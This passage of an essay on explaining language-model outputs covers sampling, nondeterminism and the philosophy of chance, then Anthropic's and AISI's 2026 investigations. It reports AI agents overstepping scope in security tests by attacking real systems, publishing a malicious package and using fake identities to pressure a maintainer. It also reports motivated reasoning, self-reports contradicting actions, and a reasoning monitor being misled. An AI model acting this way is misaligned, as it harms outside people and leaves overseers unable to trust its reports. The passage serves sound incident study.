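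Macar and colleagues also compared ways of editing the reasoning. Inserting handwritten sentences, such as an expression of doubt, had almost no effect on how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences with the same meaning had much larger effects when the model itself had produced them at that point in the reasoning, and in some cases they eliminated the blackmail. An investigator who edits the reasoning in their own words and reruns the model may therefore miss a real cause.

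In another experiment, they gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong option, such as that a professor favoured it. For 40 questions on which the hint worked, they took one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted its first sentence after the same question without the hint, then its first two sentences and so on, and let the model continue 100 times from each point. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they added sentences. The model also wrote "Wait", which often begins a correction, 30 percent less frequently when it had the hint. Many small biases had accumulated, so often no single sentence caused the false answer.

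An investigator can track the probability of the false answer as the model writes. Suppose it is 0.3 at the start, 0.35 after the fifth sentence and 0.8 after the ninth, and reaches 1 when the model gives the false answer. The changes add up to 0.7, of which 0.45 came between the fifth and ninth sentences. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) defines a step's importance by this kind of shift from what was expected before the step. It treats whether the step was necessary as a separate question. A strong model evaluating a logical formula may reach the right answer whichever step one resamples from, in which case no particular step is necessary.

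### Different text at temperature zero

Developers can control the amount of chance with the *temperature*, a number by which the program divides all the logits before computing probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the false answer in the example falls from 30 to 15.5 percent. At zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so it would never give this false answer. But on a prompt where the false answer is the more probable one, it would always give the false answer.

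In practice, even temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same text each time. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change a sum. In standard floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the program splits up its sums, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains. The resulting differences are tiny, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that they can change the top token when two scores are close.

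In September 2025, researchers at Thinking Machines Lab identified varying server load as the main reason that identical requests produce different outputs. Many people had blamed rounding together with the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish, but Willison (2025) quotes the laboratory's reply that the usual computation contains almost no steps that depend on that order. The laboratory rewrote the basic operations to be *batch-invariant*, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to Zhu (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs before the change and only one after it.

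*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the seed doesn't solve this problem, because a seed controls only the sampler's random numbers. The type of processor matters too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, and found that results differed even when the program always picked the top token. Storing numbers with 32 bits instead of the usual 16 removed nearly all the variation.

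Batch-invariant processing is slower. In a test by *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed it cut the throughput of a server handling ten others by 56 percent. The paper suggests this may be why people mostly use the method for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) tries to avoid the slower operations by padding batches to a constant shape. Most ordinary operations then give a request the same result wherever it sits in the batch.

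These methods make future runs repeatable, but they cannot recreate an old one. If an ordinary server produced the false answer when two scores were almost tied, a batch-invariant rerun may give the true answer every time. The but-for causes of the original error would then include other users' requests that arrived at the same moment. An investigator can rarely recover those requests, but can still ask why the two scores were so close.

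### Whether chance leaves anything to explain

Hempel thought that a statistical explanation must make its outcome highly probable. By that standard, an answer with a probability of 0.3 has no explanation. Richard Jeffrey objected in 1969 that we understand an unlikely result of a chance process just as well as a likely one, since the same process produces both. In 1978, Peter Railton proposed that explaining a chance event, such as the radioactive decay of an atom, means deriving its probability from the underlying laws and mechanism and then adding that the event occurred. On his account, a complete explanation of a sampled false answer would derive its probability of 0.3 from the prompt and the weights, and then note that the program drew that answer.

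Others reply that the draw belongs among the causes. They have a good case here, because a sampler's random numbers, unlike radioactive decay, usually come from a formula applied to a seed, so the seed, the prompt and the weights together determine the answer. The same prompt may also give a false answer on one run and a true one on the next, with the computation otherwise identical. The probability was then 0.3 both times, so by Lipton's test only the random number can explain the contrast.

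For a one-word answer, knowing the random number adds little of practical use. Knowing that U was 0.2 doesn't help predict which other prompts will fail, and nobody can repair a random number, though a developer can lower the temperature or the probability of the error. For a long answer, an explanation that stopped at the initial probability would leave out much more. A sentence such as "each digit takes four bits" is also sampled, but it has a meaning, it changes what the model computes next, and an investigator can replace it and see what happens. Railton's account can include such a sentence if applied to each draw in turn. The sentence then helps explain the final answer, and the explanation of the sentence itself is again a probability and the fact that the sampler drew it.

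## What the AI incident investigations of 2026 relied on

In 2026, AI agents attacked real computer systems during security tests that should have involved only practice targets. Anthropic then investigated in detail what caused the incidents involving its own Claude models, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did the same for one incident from its own tests. The agents took hundreds or thousands of steps, so these cases are much more complicated than a one-word answer about the Eiffel Tower. But both investigations concentrated on why Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 kept writing, falsely, that the systems or people it was attacking were simulated, and whether that statement explained its actions.

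### A claim that Anthropic withdrew

The four incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) all happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice network and find hidden data. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry, and 15 outside systems installed it.

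On 30 July, Anthropic described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude had regularly called the real internet a simulation, so it appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew this account in September. It now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased towards concluding that the targets were part of the exercise, despite considerable evidence against this, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

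The two accounts require different fixes. If the model made an honest mistake, closing the connection and correcting the instructions might be enough. If it explained away evidence to carry on, its training also needs to change.

AISI was more cautious about its own incident. It wrote in its August 2026 *Incident Report* that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, and that the analysis so far had produced mixed results.

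### What the model wrote and what it answered

Anthropic began by reading the reasoning that Mythos 5 wrote between its actions. At action 81, the model wrote that the registry's protection against automated sign-ups looked like the real internet. At action 82, it wrote that uploading the package to the real registry would be wrong, then concluded that the internet it could reach was probably simulated.

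To test whether the model could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly did so for only about 1 percent. It treated 72 percent as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the other 27 percent. Excluding those unaddressed results doesn't close the gap, since the reasoning favoured a real system for fewer than 2 percent of the rest.

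The false statement was therefore not due to a lack of ability. Something in the earlier text of the run changed how the model described the evidence, but this comparison removes all of that text at once and can't show which part mattered. The copies were also answering a direct question, unlike the original model.

Anthropic's second method partly fills this gap. Researchers cut the record at a chosen point, inserted a question and sampled the model's reply. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, up to 88 percent of its replies acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250, about 15 percent did, and when it published the package, around action 1,400, almost none did. The share then jumped to about 40 percent after a *compaction*, in which a model that is running out of room for text writes a summary and continues from that. The compaction changed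 the text in front of the model but not whether the internet was real, so the answers apparently depended on the text.

The wording of the question also affected the replies. The share that acknowledged possible harm rose from 13 to 27 percent when researchers described the reply as a private note that the operators would not read. When a reply acknowledged some chance of harm, researchers asked the model why it was continuing. In 56 percent of these cases it switched to claiming certainty that everything was simulated, and in only 7 percent did it stop or limit its actions. Anthropic concludes that at least one of two contradictory answers cannot be an honest report.

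The company nevertheless trusts the written reasoning and the answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less sure of replays and interpretability tools, which are sensitive to how researchers set them up. Elsewhere in the same assessment, though, it is most confident in comparisons between conditions, such as replays. Language models graded most of the outputs, and a grader that is too strict or too lenient should affect both conditions similarly.

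There is a good case for putting replays first when looking for the cause of an action because, unlike the model's written reasoning or its answers to later questions, they let investigators remove a proposed cause and see what changes. The reasoning is itself an output that needs explaining, and a later answer is a new output with its own causes. Taking the reasoning at face value had already misled Anthropic in July. It also misled one of the company's automated monitors, which flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50 percent when it could not.

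### Changing the record and running it again

In an edited replay, Anthropic's researchers changed something in the record, let the model continue from there and counted how often it still took the harmful action. When a replay ran for several turns, another Claude model simulated the tool results. Edited replay comes closest to the investigator's test of removing one proposed cause and leaving everything else unchanged.

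If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought its targets were simulated, evidence that they were real should have made it stop. The researchers added such evidence, such as genuine-looking security certificates, at the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 percent.

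This null result is good evidence that the wording "it's a simulation" was not a but-for cause of the action at that point. A null result can mean that the edit was too clumsy to have any effect, as with Macar and colleagues' handwritten sentences, but these edits changed what the model wrote.

The model avoided its original route only when a line stated that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 percent of replays.

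Anthropic ran similar tests on two other incidents. In one, an unreleased research model attacked outside systems until it recognised the name of a real company and stopped. In the other, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as the fictional target's.

| Model and moment | Change to the record | Outcome counted | Share of replays (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | None | Acted outside the exercise | about 45 |
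| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | Acted outside the exercise | about 45 |
| Mythos 5 | Plain statement that the host was real | Used the original route | 0 |
| Research model, on recognising the company | None | Stopped | 5.5 |
| Research model | Company made to look fictitious | Stopped | 0 |
| Research model | Neutral sentence placed in its reasoning | Stopped | 14 |
| Research model | Statement in its reasoning that the situation was real | Stopped | 100 |
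| Opus 4.7, on finding the company | None | Used the company's systems | 69 |
| Opus 4.7 | Record of a long-established business | Used the company's systems | 67 |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice that access was not permitted | Used the company's systems | 23 |
| Opus 4.7 | Message from the operator forbidding access | Used the company's systems | 0 |

Opus 4.7 had already written that the company was real, so more evidence of this made no difference, but evidence that the model lacked permission did. The three incidents look alike from outside, and a single explanation of "why Claude attacks real systems in tests" would have hidden this difference. The replays also show conditions that people can change, such as how clearly the instructions limit the exercise.

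The research model's decision to stop shows the risk of generalizing from a single run. The model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays, though someone who had only the transcript could reasonably have concluded that it stops when it discovers that a target is real. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, it would stop within about 120 actions half the time. If the decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

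The real company name still helps explain why the model stopped. In the replays, the model never stopped when the company was made to look fictitious. If its true chance of stopping in that case was zero, the probability of necessity is (0.055 − 0)/0.055 = 1. Because the model's answers depend partly on chance, a cause can be necessary for an outcome that remains very unlikely even when the cause is present.

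### Reminders that wore off

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 continued its attack mainly because it had already started. To test this, researchers inserted a reminder into the record, as a user message, limiting the task to the hosts, services and accounts that its instructions named. Without the reminder, the model stopped in none of the replays. When the reminder came last in the record, it stopped in 90 percent. That share fell to 55 percent when one turn of the model's own activity followed the reminder, 45 percent with two turns and 40 percent with three. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

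These results are useful to developers because they suggest repeating important limits during a long task, but they are weaker evidence about momentum itself. The turns between the reminder and the replay seem to come from the original run, so in them the model carries on as if nobody had reminded it. The model stopped in most replays with a fresh reminder, so it would rarely have produced such a record. In Halpern and Pearl's terms, the researchers changed something earlier while holding the later turns at their actual values. The model may have been continuing its own activity, or following the example of a record in which it had already ignored the instruction. Putting the same amount of unrelated text after the reminder would at least show how much of the decline was due to distance alone.

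### Two ways of reading activations

Anthropic also used two interpretability tools to look for signs that the model's internal state differed from what it wrote. A *natural language autoencoder* takes the model's activations at some point in the text and produces a paragraph describing what they represent. Unlike the features of a sparse autoencoder, these paragraphs need no labelling, but the tool can confabulate, producing a plausible description of something that isn't there.

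The *template lens* is simpler. For a given word, researchers average the model's activations just before that word across a large collection of texts. They then measure how closely an activation from the run resembles this average. A close match with the average for "perhaps" suggests the model is representing something like uncertainty, even if it doesn't write the word. The lens gives only one score per word, so it can't show what the uncertainty is about.

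At 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly described its environment as simulated. At 44 of these (19 percent), the autoencoder's paragraphs indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding reasoning expressed no doubt. The template lens showed uncertainty words at 11.6 percent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated and 8.2 percent in matched sentences.

Anthropic calls these results weakly suggestive, which seems right. The lens showed only a small difference. Anthropic gives no comparable baseline for the 19 percent, so it is hard to know how often the autoencoder would indicate "this is real" in an ordinary run. In the model's answers to follow-up questions, the autoencoder gave stable signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 cases, or 4 percent. Some of the autoencoder's descriptions in these cases, such as "building a justification for continuing",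 may restate what the model was openly writing.

Anthropic had sounded more certain earlier, in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. It wrote that interpretability analyses indicated Mythos 5 was aware, while taking reckless actions, that they were transgressive.

Both tools read activations without changing them, so they provide evidence only of association, the first of Pearl's three levels. Even a perfect reading of a hidden doubt would not show that the doubt affected the next action, or that the model would have acted differently without it.

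### Looking for the cause in training

Changes in context can explain why Mythos 5 acted differently in two replays, but not why it was so prone to this kind of reasoning. Anthropic searched the model's training data for an explanation but could not identify a single root cause.

In about 0.025 percent of training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest conduct by saying, correctly, that the website or application was simulated. A model trained mostly in simulations may assume it is in one whenever it is unsure, which would help explain the false statement. But this conduct became less common as training went on, so training apparently did not reward it consistently.

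A second piece of evidence comes from exercises in which the task is impossible and the model is rewarded only for accepting that it is. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these exercises and one without, and released the version without them because employees found it more usable. Anthropic also suspected that the exercises made the model lazy. It now considers leaving them out a mistake.

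Researchers later took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further with a broader set of exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the copy's average fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 after the extra training. The Mythos 5 that Anthropic released averaged 4.1. This experiment intervened on a type-level cause that a developer can change, but the scores come from simulated scenarios. Anthropic doesn't report replaying the registry incident with the alternative version, which would have tested whether the missing exercises mattered to that attack.

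Anthropic replayed the incident with other finished models, starting from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan. Mythos 5 declined to take the next step about 23 percent of the time, its successor Mythos 5.1 about 85 percent, and Claude Opus 5 every time. The foil in these replays is a different model given the same text, so they show that the text alone did not determine the outcome. Anthropic warns that each newer model was continuing another model's actions for a single turn, so the rates may not predict what it would do in a run of its own.

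### AISI's edited summaries

In AISI's incident, the institute had deliberately given the models internet access. It ran seven models a total of 122 times on two practice networks and later found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious run, it tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer caught the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

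The August report lists several contributing factors, as an accident report would. They include a very hard task, open internet access, monitoring not designed for such conduct, and the lack of an instruction against deceiving people. Some prompts also wrongly ruled out the intended solution. AISI notes that this error can't be the whole explanation, because the agent behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions.

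Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, then studied the most serious run for AISI. They took the summary from a compaction just before the model submitted its malicious code, and used it as the start of every replay:

1. Replace misleading terms in the summary, such as "personas" for real people, with neutral ones.
2. Add up to 16 further edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.
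3. Let the model resume its task for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions.
4. Separately, give the model the same summary and ask it about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

A summary is much easier to edit consistently than a record of several hundred actions. Using one is also realistic, because models on long tasks regularly continue from summaries.

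After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not, when asked, that attacking would be out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 replays with all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25. The true rate with that section could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent, but the drop from 25 to 3 is far too large to be chance, so the explicit prohibition clearly made a difference where facts about the maintainer had not. AISI counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so not all of these replays included a completed harmful action.

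This gap between answers and conduct is the clearest evidence in either investigation against using self-reports to explain actions. The same model, starting from the same summary, could correctly say that an attack would hurt someone and then carry it out. The size of the gap depended on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of seven models often attacked despite saying yes. Only three models showed a clear gap when the question was just whether the maintainer was real.

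### Reasons that were not causes

Mythos 5 gave many reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues considered 15 kinds of them clearly invalid. In 90 percent of its answers, the model cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, although human developers often use such assistants. In 34 percent, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. It also cited timestamps from 2026 as signs of a fake world, although the year was in fact 2026.

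Every invalid reason the researchers observed supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. These reasons became more frequent as the attack went on, even though in 18 of 25 runs another model judged that the new evidence counted against any link to the exercise. Mythos 5 also gave more of them than less capable Claude models did, so a general lack of ability is unlikely to explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

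Some of the 16 edits removed details that the model had cited as evidence, and the attacks continued. Those details were therefore not but-for causes of continuing in the replays. The researchers had removed terms such as "personas" from every version, so those terms were not but-for causes either. The summary kept the model's own list of next steps, which included the attack. The edits added doubts about this plan but didn't delete it, so the plan may have caused much of the behavior that the stated reasons seemed to cause. A replay with the same facts and no plan would test this.

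### From one run to a hundred scenarios

To find out whether the incident was isolated, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security exercises and ran eight models on them. Each run began with a summary of failed attempts, as in the original incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. The rate was 1 percent for Opus 5, 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1, and zero for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

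The wider test meets the investigators' demand that an explanation predict other failures. It also changes the question from why Mythos 5 attacked this maintainer to which models attack outsiders during difficult exercises, and AISI needed to answer both. The wider test shows that the behaviour is not unique to one run, but only the experiment with edited summaries tests what kept that run going.

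The wider test has its own problem, because some models suspected that the setup was artificial. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89 percent of runs that the results it received were fabricated. Mythos 5 considered that its alignment might be under test in only 2 percent of runs, while newer Claude models did so much more often. A model that behaves well because it suspects such a test may behave differently when it doesn't suspect one.

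### Where the accounts differ

Anthropic published its own assessment of the incident on 23 October, the same day as AISI's investigation. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. Anthropic examined the most serious run closely and then the other eight. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic rated the incident as comparable in seriousness to the registry attack.

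Both organisations found that Mythos 5 behaved worst and that newer Claude models did much better. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. Anthropic's experiment with the extra exercises only partly supports the training explanation, because it measured success in simulated scenarios, where models suspecting a test could also have influenced the scores.

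Anthropic's and AISI's replays also appear to conflict over what stops Mythos 5. In Anthropic's replays, one plain statement that a host was real completely stopped the original route. In AISI's, none of 16 edits, which included equally plain statements, stopped the model. The most likely reason for the difference is where the statements appeared. Anthropic put its line in the latest result the model had received and watched the next few turns, while AISI put its edits in a summary and watched for up to 50 turns. The reminders that wore off after three turns fit this explanation. The incidents also differed, and nobody has run both designs on the same incident.

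The two teams' agreement on biased reasoning is reassuring, but they did not work fully independently. AISI (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent, and the teams used different designs, but they shared and discussed their findings as they worked. Outsiders can check some of the evidence, because Anthropic published the full transcript of the registry attack and AISI published its edited summary with names and sensitive details removed. Repeating the replays would require a version of Mythos 5 without its usual safeguards, which the public can't get.

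Both organisations therefore turned to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic's agreement gives METR transcripts from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information with it, initially for eight weeks. AISI is giving METR its transcripts and related access for a separate review, which had not yet taken place when Järviniemi and colleagues published their report.

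### Why neither investigation used patching

Neither Anthropic's September assessment nor AISI's investigation used activation patching, attribution patching or an attribution graph. AISI's report contains no analysis of activations. Neither gives a reason, but several are plausible.

Scale is the obvious obstacle to examining the model's internals. The registry attack took 1,881 actions, and in AISI's scenarios one model often filled its limit of a million tokens. By Kramár and colleagues' way of counting, Chinchilla would have about 2.6 trillion places to patch in a million tokens. But Anthropic had enough computing power to run its autoencoder on thousands of answers, and a researcher could study only the few hundred tokens around one decision instead of patching the whole transcript.

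A long course of action also has no obvious single quantity to measure, because a model can express commitment to a plan in many ways. This is a good reason not to use patching on the attack as a whole. It applies less to the false statement, because at some points the model had to write either "simulated" or "real", and researchers could have measured the logit difference between those two words.

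Clean contrast prompts were scarce because most edits didn't change the model's behavior. Anthropic found at least one good candidate, the statement that a host was real. Replacing it with a neutral line of the same length would give two nearly identical records, one in which the model used its original route and one in which it didn't. Patching activations between them might show how the model used that information. AISI probably couldn't have done this, since its report describes access to the models' full reasoning but not to their activations.

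The investigators may also have needed patching less than it seems. They mainly wanted to know whether a hidden awareness that the targets were real could have changed what Mythos 5 did, and the edited replays gave indirect evidence on this. Doubts that the model wrote down had not made it act less often, so an unspoken doubt would probably not have stopped it either. Patching could test this directly, by suppressing any internal representation of "this is real" and counting how often the model still attacked.
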